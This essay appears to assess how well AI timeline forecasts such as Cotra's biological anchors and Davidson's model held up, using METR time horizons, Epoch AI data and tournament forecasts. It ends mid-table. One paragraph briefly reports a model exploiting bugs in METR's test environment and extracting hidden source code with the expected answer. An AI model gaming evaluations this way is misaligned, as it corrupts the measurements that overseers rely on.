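METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever task length doubles, and the model's horizon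 is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

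| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated by then.

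The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The last rate is about 17-fold growth a year. These figures depend on which tasks are used. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which probably inflated the growth rate for that period. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5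 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 113 days.

Long horizons are hard to measure. The 2026 set has 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts.

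*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tasks that METR released in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the new horizon is about 7.5 times Opus 4.5's, or nearly three doublings in a year.

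All of these figures are for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, and finds similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The trend can be hard to estimate even within one field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every eight months, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Three months later its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend.

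### Cotra's horizons and METR's

Cotra's short, medium and long anchors also assume different lengths of time, from seconds to years, and Astral Codex Ten compares them with METR's results. It argues that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because existing AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that "years" is too long because people can split most projects into parts that take less than a year.

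But METR's horizon describes what a finished system can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length describes how much experience a network must go through in training before it gets useful feedback. Her short-horizon anchor assumes that developers can train a transformative system mostly on feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes, even if the finished system carries out long projects.

On that reading, METR's results support the short-horizon anchor. Pre-training gives a language model feedback on every word or piece of a word it predicts, which is about as short as a horizon can be. Reinforcement learning lengthens the horizon, since the reward often comes only at the end of an attempt. Even so, models trained with about 10²⁹ effective FLOP could complete half of five-hour software tasks. The medium-horizon anchor, whose median horizon is nine hours, requires 5.4 OOMs more. The gap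 doesn't refute that anchor, because its requirement is for a brain-sized network that could transform the economy, but it does suggest that systems can learn long tasks without a huge number of equally long training examples. Cotra wrote in 2020 that training on short tasks might carry over to longer ones.

METR's November tests, which included work that depends on judgement, provide some evidence on the other side. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Cotra's longer horizons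 represent this difficulty. If transformative AI needs that kind of judgement, and skill at quickly checkable tasks doesn't supply it, the longer horizons could still prove right for part of the training.

### Has AI reached 20% automation?

With its original settings, the online version of Davidson's model reaches 20% automation around 2036, according to John Crox. That is about three years earlier than in the best-guess scenario of Davidson's report. Davidson equated automating 6% of tasks with about $3 trillion a year of added output, so 20% would add about $10 trillion a year.

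Nobody can calculate this percentage from economic data, because Davidson's definition concerns what AI could do. Low adoption could mean either that AI can't do the work or that companies have been slow to use it. To calculate the percentage, we would need a list of all cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and a test of AI on a representative sample. Existing tests favour tasks with a clear right answer because those are easier to score. It is also unclear how much of a task AI has automated when it drafts a document that a person then has to check.

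A long METR horizon doesn't settle whether AI abilities arrived when the models implied. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the people it timed were new to the project, so an experienced employee might do an "eight-hour" task much faster. Second, the tasks come from a few technical fields. Third, most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. AI did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and AI's results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

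Reliability matters too, because a system that fails half the time often isn't worth using without supervision. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios imply that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks that take people about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. Those estimates are converted from another index of capability, which may exaggerate the difference, and Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic. But the conversion error would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

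Direct trials on office work gave similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Davidson's definition is more lenient, because it allows a year to build tools and reorganise the work around the AI. His threshold also requires AI to do only a fifth of tasks, so AI could reach it while still falling short in most jobs.

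The best evidence for a high percentage comes from AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

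Davidson's formula gives a rough estimate of the share of tasks that AI automated. In the formula, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. If AI caused half of the acceleration, multiplying output by 1.5, the share is between 13% and 33%. If AI caused the whole doubling, the share is between 21% and 50%. Anthropic could therefore have passed 20% automation of its own research by October 2026.

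This calculation treats faster progress in capabilities as if it were higher research output, although extra compute also contributes to that progress. The evidence is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

The evidence doesn't suggest that AI could automate a fifth of all cognitive work by the end of 2025. Crox guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and research was one of the areas where AI was most useful. Davidson's model is consistent with this even with the measured compute of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 2.9 orders of magnitude below his threshold of 10³² FLOP for 20% automation.

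The date of 2036 still looks too late. According to Crox, research automation in Davidson's model runs only one to two years ahead of automation in the rest of the economy. If a leading company automated 20% of its research in 2026, that lag would put 20% automation across the economy in the late 2020s. For 2036 to be right, either the estimate for Anthropic must be much too high or AI must take far longer to master other kinds of work. The second is a serious possibility, given the weak results on judgement and office tasks.

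### More ability from the same training run

Abilities arrived early partly because developers began releasing reasoning models in September 2024. These models gained ability without much larger training runs, but they use more compute each time someone runs them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows the effect. It puts models on one scale by combining many benchmarks, 59 of them in the version that Epoch AI describes, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed in 2025. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

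score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models link them. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The record score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models, according to Epoch AI. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a particularly clean comparison, because DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, a rise of more than a year's progress at the rate for non-reasoning models.

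We can use the same data to estimate roughly how much extra training compute would produce these gains. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter version took ten times as much compute as the 7-billion version, and it scored 15 points higher. Among the Llama 3.1 models, 51 times as much compute added 14 points, or 8 points for each factor of ten. At these rates, the extra 8 points a year among reasoning models match the gain from a further 3- to 10-fold yearly increase in training compute. But two model families are weak evidence, and the benefit of more compute seems to shrink for the largest models.

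It is less clear how much of the acceleration came from reasoning. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, the best was a separate straight line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as before. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so the acceleration may be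 smaller elsewhere.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the shift to run-time compute is too small to explain much of Cotra's error, because her anchors span so many orders of magnitude. That is right for the higher anchors, since a tenfold reduction in compute hardly matters to an anchor 9 orders of magnitude away. But it closes about half of the remaining distance to the short-horizon anchor, and the nearest anchors determine the chance of transformative AI in the 2020s.

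The larger problem for these forecasting models is that training compute alone no longer determines what a system can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking, according to Epoch AI, and versions allowed to write more tend to perform better. One training run therefore produces a range of abilities at different prices. The ECI uses each model's best score at any setting, so it records only the top of that range. The forecasting models have to replace a single training requirement with a trade-off, in which a smaller training run can reach the same ability if the user pays more for each answer.

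Cotra's model leaves out the price of each answer, but Davidson's includes it by requiring enough chips to run the AI that replaces workers. If a system writes 15 times as much text to finish a task, it needs roughly 15 times as many chips to replace the same number of people. Reasoning can therefore bring forward the date when AI can do a task by more than the date when it can do that task cheaply and on a large scale.

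## Would correct inputs have produced a correct forecast?

If wrong inputs caused the errors in these forecasts, replacing those inputs with measured values should correct the dates. John Crox tried this in February 2025 with the online version of Davidson's model. With its original settings, the online version reaches full automation in about 2040, a few years earlier than the main scenario in Davidson's report. With Crox's settings, it does so in late 2028, but most of that change comes from a new guess about the training requirement rather than from measurements.

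### Crox's two changes

The first change was to the growth rates. With the original settings, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Crox took Epoch AI's estimates that physical compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together give about 12-fold. To reproduce this, he made the share of the world's chips that goes to AI training grow faster. He left total spending on chips alone, because the AI boom had not yet done much to raise chip production. (He also kept Davidson's figure for the returns to software research, and had research inputs grow faster instead.)

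The second change was to the training requirement, which Crox cut from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

| Settings | Growth in effective compute | Training requirement (FLOP) | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5-fold a year | 10³⁶ | 2040 |
| Measured growth only | 12-fold a year | 10³⁶ | Late 2034 |
| New requirement only | 2.5-fold a year | 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| Both | 12-fold a year | 2 × 10³² | Late 2028 |

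Crox attributes about half of the total change to the growth rates, but the split depends on which input we change first. If we start with faster growth, the forecast moves about five years earlier, and lowering the requirement then moves it another six. If we start with the requirement, the forecast moves eight years earlier, and faster growth then adds a little over three. In either order, the requirement accounts for more than half of the eleven years between 2040 and late 2028.

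Such a big increase in growth saves only five years partly because the model doesn't let growth continue at that rate. The largest training run can use at most 10% of the available computing power, and after that it can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. With the original settings, the run reaches this limit around 2029, and physical compute then grows only about 25% a year, apart from slow improvements in hardware.

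The first change is a proper diagnostic test because it puts later measurements into the old model and leaves everything else as it was. The result is late 2034. The second change is different because it alters the training requirement, which nobody has measured.

### Where the new requirement came from

Crox estimated the effective training compute of the best systems of late 2024. He began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because its parameter count and number of training tokens are public. He estimated its physical compute as six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adjusting for algorithmic progress since 2022 raised this to about 5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he had to guess the parameter counts from the companies' prices. His final estimate for the best systems was about 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

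He then guessed that these systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and going from 20% to 100% takes another 4. A system at 2.5% is therefore a little over 5 OOMs from full automation, which raises the requirement from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³².

(The online model counts algorithmic progress from 2022 instead of 2020. At threefold progress a year, 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms is about 2 × 10³³ with those of 2020. That is close to the median of Cotra's genome anchor, so Crox's figure is well inside her range, even though he didn't use her anchors to get it.)

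Crox acknowledges that the evidence for 2.5% is suggestive at best. METR had found that the models of mid-2024 could do technical tasks that took a good researcher about 30 minutes. On RE-Bench, a harder METR test of machine-learning research, the models of late 2024 scored about as well as human experts working for four hours, though people improved much more than the models when given longer. As a sanity check, Crox also considered what the automation would be worth. Automating 1% of a researcher's work should be worth about 1% of the researcher's pay, or about $500 a month for someone who earns $500,000 a year. He thought researchers would probably pay more than that for the AI tools they had.

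An error in this guess matters much less than an error in the effective FLOP gap. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable, and on Davidson's scale that range covers about 1.5 OOMs, or 17 months at 12-fold annual growth. Davidson thought the effective FLOP gap between 20% and 100% could be anywhere from 1 to 8 OOMs, a difference of six and a half years at the same growth rate. Crox's re-run uses Davidson's central guess of 4 OOMs.

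Crox also combined two quantities that don't match. He estimated a share of AI research tasks, but the requirement is for automating the whole economy, which is harder to automate than AI research. In Davidson's model, AI can automate 20% of AI research by the time it can automate 6% of all tasks. So the systems of 2024 were further from full automation than the 2.5% implies, probably by less than an order of magnitude.

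Crox's headline date of 2030 doesn't come directly from the re-run either. He built three scenarios in a spreadsheet because the online model made it hard to control growth year by year. The scenarios leave out most of AI's help with research until the last year before full automation, and two of them slow growth to allow for cost.

| Scenario | Share of AI research automatable in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
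|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOMs | No slowdown | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOMs | Compute slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, algorithms from 3-fold to 2.25-fold | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOMs | Compute slows to 1.5-fold a year, algorithms stay at 1.5-fold | About 2035 |

Crox gives 2030 as the mean, which is roughly the average of the three dates.

### Is algorithmic progress enough?

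Scott Alexander went further in a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to present-day expectations. In support, he reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox got late 2034 with those numbers, and reached 2030 only by also using the lower requirement.

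In the retrospective, Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox puts the growth in Davidson's model at 2.5-fold. Cotra's inputs can produce either number, depending on the period. Multiplying her growth rates for physical compute and algorithmic progress gives 3.5-fold to 4.1-fold a year before 2025 and 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold after 2025.

So 3.6 is a fair description of what Cotra expected up to 2025. But Alexander explains the units of his comparison with the example of spending that grows 1.4-fold a year, which is Cotra's rate for the years after 2025. If he used that rate for her forecast, he set her slower later growth against measurements from before 2025, which makes her spending forecast look worse than it was. The total would then be about 2.4-fold. (The retrospective also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical compute alone,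 so it's possible that one number ended up in the other's place.)

Whether Alexander's main claim is right depends on the date that Cotra's model produces, so none of this settles it. We can estimate that date for the medium-horizon anchor, which she thought most likely. The table shows when a developer could afford the anchor's median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, using her forecasts of spending and chip prices throughout.

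| Algorithmic progress | Cotra's 1,000-fold cap | Median requirement affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2 years (Cotra) | Kept | About 2044 |
| Halving every 16 months (the ImageNet study) | Removed | About 2039 |
| Threefold a year | Kept | About 2044 |
| Threefold a year | Removed | 2032 |
| Sixfold a year | Removed | Late 2028 |

In the third row, we correct the rate of algorithmic progress but keep Cotra's cap on the total, and the date doesn't change. Her slower rate would have reached the cap by 2040, so faster progress only reaches it sooner. Developers would still have to wait until the mid-2040s for enough physical compute.

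Without the cap, Alexander is right about Cotra's model. Threefold progress brings the date forward by 12 years, to within a couple of years of 2030, with no change to the anchor. But this requires removing the cap as well as correcting the rate of progress, and removing the cap is harder to defend from data. The cap was a guess about how much improvement is possible for a transformative model. Researchers haven't measured that, though they have measured how fast algorithms improved on text and benchmarks.

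The cap may also explain why this sensitivity was easy to miss. In 2022, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast on Astral Codex Ten and tried the faster ImageNet rate in Cotra's spreadsheet. He also slowed the doubling of compute per dollar to every 3.5 years, lowered the ceiling on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, reduced economic growth and dropped the genome anchor. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. Because he made them all together, he couldn't have seen the effect of faster algorithmic progress alone.

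A more formal analysis might have caught the problem. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who also objected to Cotra's use of single values instead of distributions. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, though he had two more years of data. In the table, plausible values for algorithmic progress spread the date for a single anchor over about 16 years, which suggests how much difference a distribution could have made.

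### Did everything depend on one or two inputs?

The blogger nostalgebraist made a related criticism of Cotra's report. According to Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model added little to its assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. If Moore's Law continues long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of compute. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

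Alexander doesn't accept the main point. He argues that cheaper chips are one background assumption among many, and that the model is still useful for turning the assumptions into a date. Cotra's inputs mostly support his view. On those inputs, effective compute has to rise by about 7 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2044 to reach the medium-horizon median. Higher spending supplies 2.6 of these, cheaper chips 2.3 and better algorithms 2.3, so the forecast depended on cheaper chips no more than on either of the other two.

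The aside turned out to matter more than the main argument. Cotra had put about equal weight on three inputs but had good evidence for only two. This can be easy to miss in an elaborate model, because a careful estimate of the brain's computation doesn't improve a growth rate borrowed from another field.

### Other ways to get to 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario project, got an early date from Cotra's model by a different route. He recalls that when her spreadsheet came out, he set each parameter to what he believed and got a median of around 2030. He disagreed with her mainly about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. He thought her distribution should be "substantially to the left", meaning much less compute, and he worried that the requirement might fall faster than she projected.

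This is a recollection from years later, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 2020. But Kokotajlo did argue publicly at the time that her requirements were too high, while praising the framework. He compared the framework to a climate model and said everyone's timelines should be variations on it. Someone who thought data was the bottleneck, for instance, could express this by raising the requirement and changing how fast it fell.

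At least three corrections lead to about 2030: speeding up algorithmic progress and removing the caps, lowering the requirement, or, like Crox, doing some of both. We can't tell from the date alone which is right. If the requirement is lower than Cotra thought, AI is already closer to the target than she estimated. If algorithms are improving faster, AI is as far from the target as she thought but is approaching it more quickly, and a slowdown in research would delay the date much more.

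People who corrected the inputs a few years earlier often got later dates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* adjusted for slower hardware progress and greater uncertainty about the inputs, and its forecast was later and more spread out than Cotra's. Researchers who put tournament forecasters' answers into her model also got later dates. These corrections looked reasonable at the time, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that the right inputs were easy to find in 2020.

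### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

A forecast can be badly wrong even if its inputs are right. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and projected that the best supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did in 2008. He also expected human-level AI around that time, but it wasn't developed.

Moravec's forecast is the opening example in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues with several generations of forecasters, ending with Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky says that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need to build it with a given amount of knowledge. Only the first is easy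 to plot on a graph. Moravec was right about the first but didn't know the other two.

Cotra could reply that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a brain, while she also included the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky thinks this repeats Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when a computer can be supplied with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

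The analogy with energy shows that there is no reason for AI to need the same amount of compute as a brain, but it doesn't show that compute is uninformative. Researchers had already found by 2020 that language models improve predictably with training compute, whereas nobody has found a similar relationship between a machine's power use and its intelligence. The relationship with compute can be used to predict how well a model guesses text, but not how well it must do so to transform the economy. The anchors were supposed to supply that threshold. Yudkowsky's objection still holds on this narrower point, because nothing that happened between 2020 and 2025 confirmed any of the anchors.

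Yudkowsky also objects to treating algorithmic progress as a multiplier. He says researchers look for a different method rather than slightly reducing the compute that the forecaster's method needs each year. He tests Cotra's halving time of two to three years against past systems. If it were right, a language model using only techniques from 2017 or earlier should match GPT-2 with about twice the compute, and a system built with 2006 technology should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go system.

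Later research supports him on the size of the effect. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 compute levels, far more than a halving every two years would give. Because that estimate is finite, a forecaster can sometimes include a change of method in the model as a multiplier, as long as the multiplier is large enough. The Go example is harder to model this way, because in 2006 nobody knew how to train networks with many layers, and it isn't clear that any amount of extra compute would have made up for that.

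Yudkowsky's imagined Open Philanthropy has a good reply. If the method in Cotra's report would work, the compute it needs is an upper limit on the requirement, which is useful to know. If the method might not work, the true requirement could be higher, and Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling the forecast too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He answers that we can learn very little about the date from the anchors, and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

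Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds to the dialogue and describes the model as a tool for informing timelines. He thought the comparison with earlier failures did little to undermine Cotra's report. Judged as such a tool, the forecast hasn't failed. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and nothing so far contradicts that. But a range this wide doesn't help much in deciding whether to prepare for 2030 or 2055.

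### Has the paradigm changed?

Yudkowsky expected something to replace or greatly improve on the methods of 2020 well before 2050. In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Alexander says this hasn't happened. The trends Cotra relied on have mostly continued, and Alexander finds only two breaks in the history of AI. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, with reasoning models. He considers the second break too small to count as a new paradigm. He still credits Yudkowsky with the structure of the argument, which was that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people found something better. The first seems to be happening.

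A LessWrong user, replying also in 2026, disagreed about reasoning models, arguing that they are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 was a big improvement on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute, so the relationship between training compute and ability that Cotra's forecast depended on had changed. One commenter defended her, arguing that run-time compute can't substitute for training compute indefinitely because it soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person.

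Both sides have a point, because the size of the effect depends on whether reasoning gave only a one-time gain. A tenfold reduction in pre-training compute is 1 OOM, which brings Cotra's date forward by about two and a half years at the growth rates she expected after 2025. That is small next to an error of 12 years or more. If reasoning made progress permanently faster, as the steeper trends since 2024 suggest, the effect grows every year and Alexander is wrong to set it aside.

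Yudkowsky also suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody has built a network that large, so this is untested. Models have gone far beyond GPT-4, but with new training methods as well as more compute.

The LessWrong reply also argues that rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel, but only if every quantity is known to within a small factor. If someone multiplies five quantities and gets each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. A single unknown quantity can ruin the answer, and averaging several guesses at it helps only if the guesses have some connection to the truth.

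The reply gives Cotra's evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for most of the computation, as a counterexample. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them hardly changes the median. That is true of the median, but a reader in 2020 who wanted to know the chance of transformative AI by 2031 was relying on the low anchors, and the high anchors couldn't offset errors in those.

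The retrospective is right that Cotra's assumption of smooth progress did well where it could be checked. The largest training run in 2025 was close to the size she forecast, and capability measures have mostly improved steadily. The retrospective's description of algorithmic progress as measurable is harder to support, because reasonable definitions put the gain since 2020 anywhere from about tenfold to almost 8,000-fold. A model that multiplies by this gain can't be more precise than the estimate of it.

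The strongest defence of the framework is that it let people find the mistake. Cotra listed each input separately, said which ones she had researched least, and gave readers a spreadsheet. Even *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, which rejected her conclusion, found the report useful because people could build their own models from it. Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier AI looks better than her median so far, but he offered few numbers, so his argument contains much less to correct.

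### Were the inputs chosen to suit the date?

A more personal criticism is that the date came before the model. Yudkowsky cites "Platt's Law", a joke from the 1980s that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did with its date of about 2050. He suggests that "tunable underdetermined parameters" allowed the model to produce a date that people already found respectable. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review raised the same concern. Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although they rested on very different ideas. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a similar date, 2052, and an earlier survey of 352 AI experts had a median of 2062.

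One commenter on Alexander's retrospective argued that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted some other input until the result looked reasonable again. The commenter didn't accuse her of doing this on purpose, but pointed to her 2022 update, which moved her median ten years earlier, in the same direction as opinion around her. She attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. The update also changed several inputs, which shows there was plenty of room to adjust the model.

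Alexander replied that the details had made him less suspicious. Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, she disclosed that she had adjusted its result, and even the unadjusted rate would have been much too slow. The calculation for the medium-horizon anchor supports him. With the ImageNet rate and no cap, the forecast date is about 2039. Her discretionary choices about algorithms therefore delayed the forecast date by about five years, and the evidence available to her accounts for the other seven years, from 2032 to 2039.

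She also assumed that chip prices would improve faster than they had recently, and that spending on a training run would reach $1 billion by 2025. Both assumptions made the forecast earlier, so she did not always lean towards a later date. She could still have been aiming for 2050, though, by nudging some inputs up and others down.

An engineer who worked on Davidson's model says that its basic structure and argument existed by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, and that Davidson spent the following year on features, feedback and checks. This is some evidence that Open Philanthropy was not holding back a forecast with earlier dates until it was safe to publish, although the model came out two months after ChatGPT had changed public opinion about AI.

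None of this rules out an unconscious bias towards a comfortable answer. When Kokotajlo described getting 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet, Yudkowsky asked why he didn't just admit that the intuition came first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, although he found the two hard to separate. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, but said that a model is still useful for making those beliefs explicit.

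### The re-run has the same problem

Alexander says that Crox's 2030 "matches the current vibes", but agreement with respectable opinion can't be a reason to trust that date if it is a reason to distrust Cotra's 2050. Crox chose the new requirement by judgement, and he published his re-run when the heads of several AI companies were already predicting human-level AI within a few years. Since 2030 is still in the future, nobody can yet say whether the corrected model is right.

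His scenarios also include predictions for earlier years, some of which can now be checked. In the aggressive scenario, AI can automate every task by the end of 2026, but in early December of that year it was nowhere near able to. In the conservative scenario, AI doesn't begin to speed up AI research significantly until the early 2030s. That looks wrong too, if METR was right that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026 and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

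The central scenario is doing better. In it, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. METR's estimate implies a share between 13% and 50% at Anthropic, but that range is so wide that the scenario would have been hard to contradict.

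## Did other forecasters of the same years do better?

The closest comparison for Cotra's forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 89 experts in subjects related to existential risk. Some of the tournament's questions nearly matched Cotra's inputs. Her forecast for the largest training run of 2025 was much better than the participants', although extending the right trend line would have worked about as well. On algorithms, the superforecasters came slightly closer than she did.

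### What the superforecasters expected

The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would use $35 million of compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million by Epoch AI's estimate, so it had probably exceeded the 2024 forecast before the tournament ended. The forecasters couldn't have known this, because OpenAI didn't announce the model until March 2023.

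Their longer-range forecasts were further off. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years. That puts the most expensive training run of 2050 at about $300 million, which Grok 4's training run exceeded in 2025.

Many of the forecasters estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Teams with low forecasts argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that fast growth couldn't last, and that cheaper chips would offset the growth in model size. Cotra instead asked how much a company could afford to spend on something so valuable. Her forecast for 2025 was 2.5 times too high, while theirs was about ten times too low. The outcome, about $400 million in 2020 dollars, fell between her main forecast and her conservative alternative of $300 million.

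The next table extends the superforecasters' 2024 medians to 2025 using the growth rates their forecasts imply. It does not adjust for the small difference between Cotra's 2020 dollars and the tournament's 2021 dollars.

| | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters (2022) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
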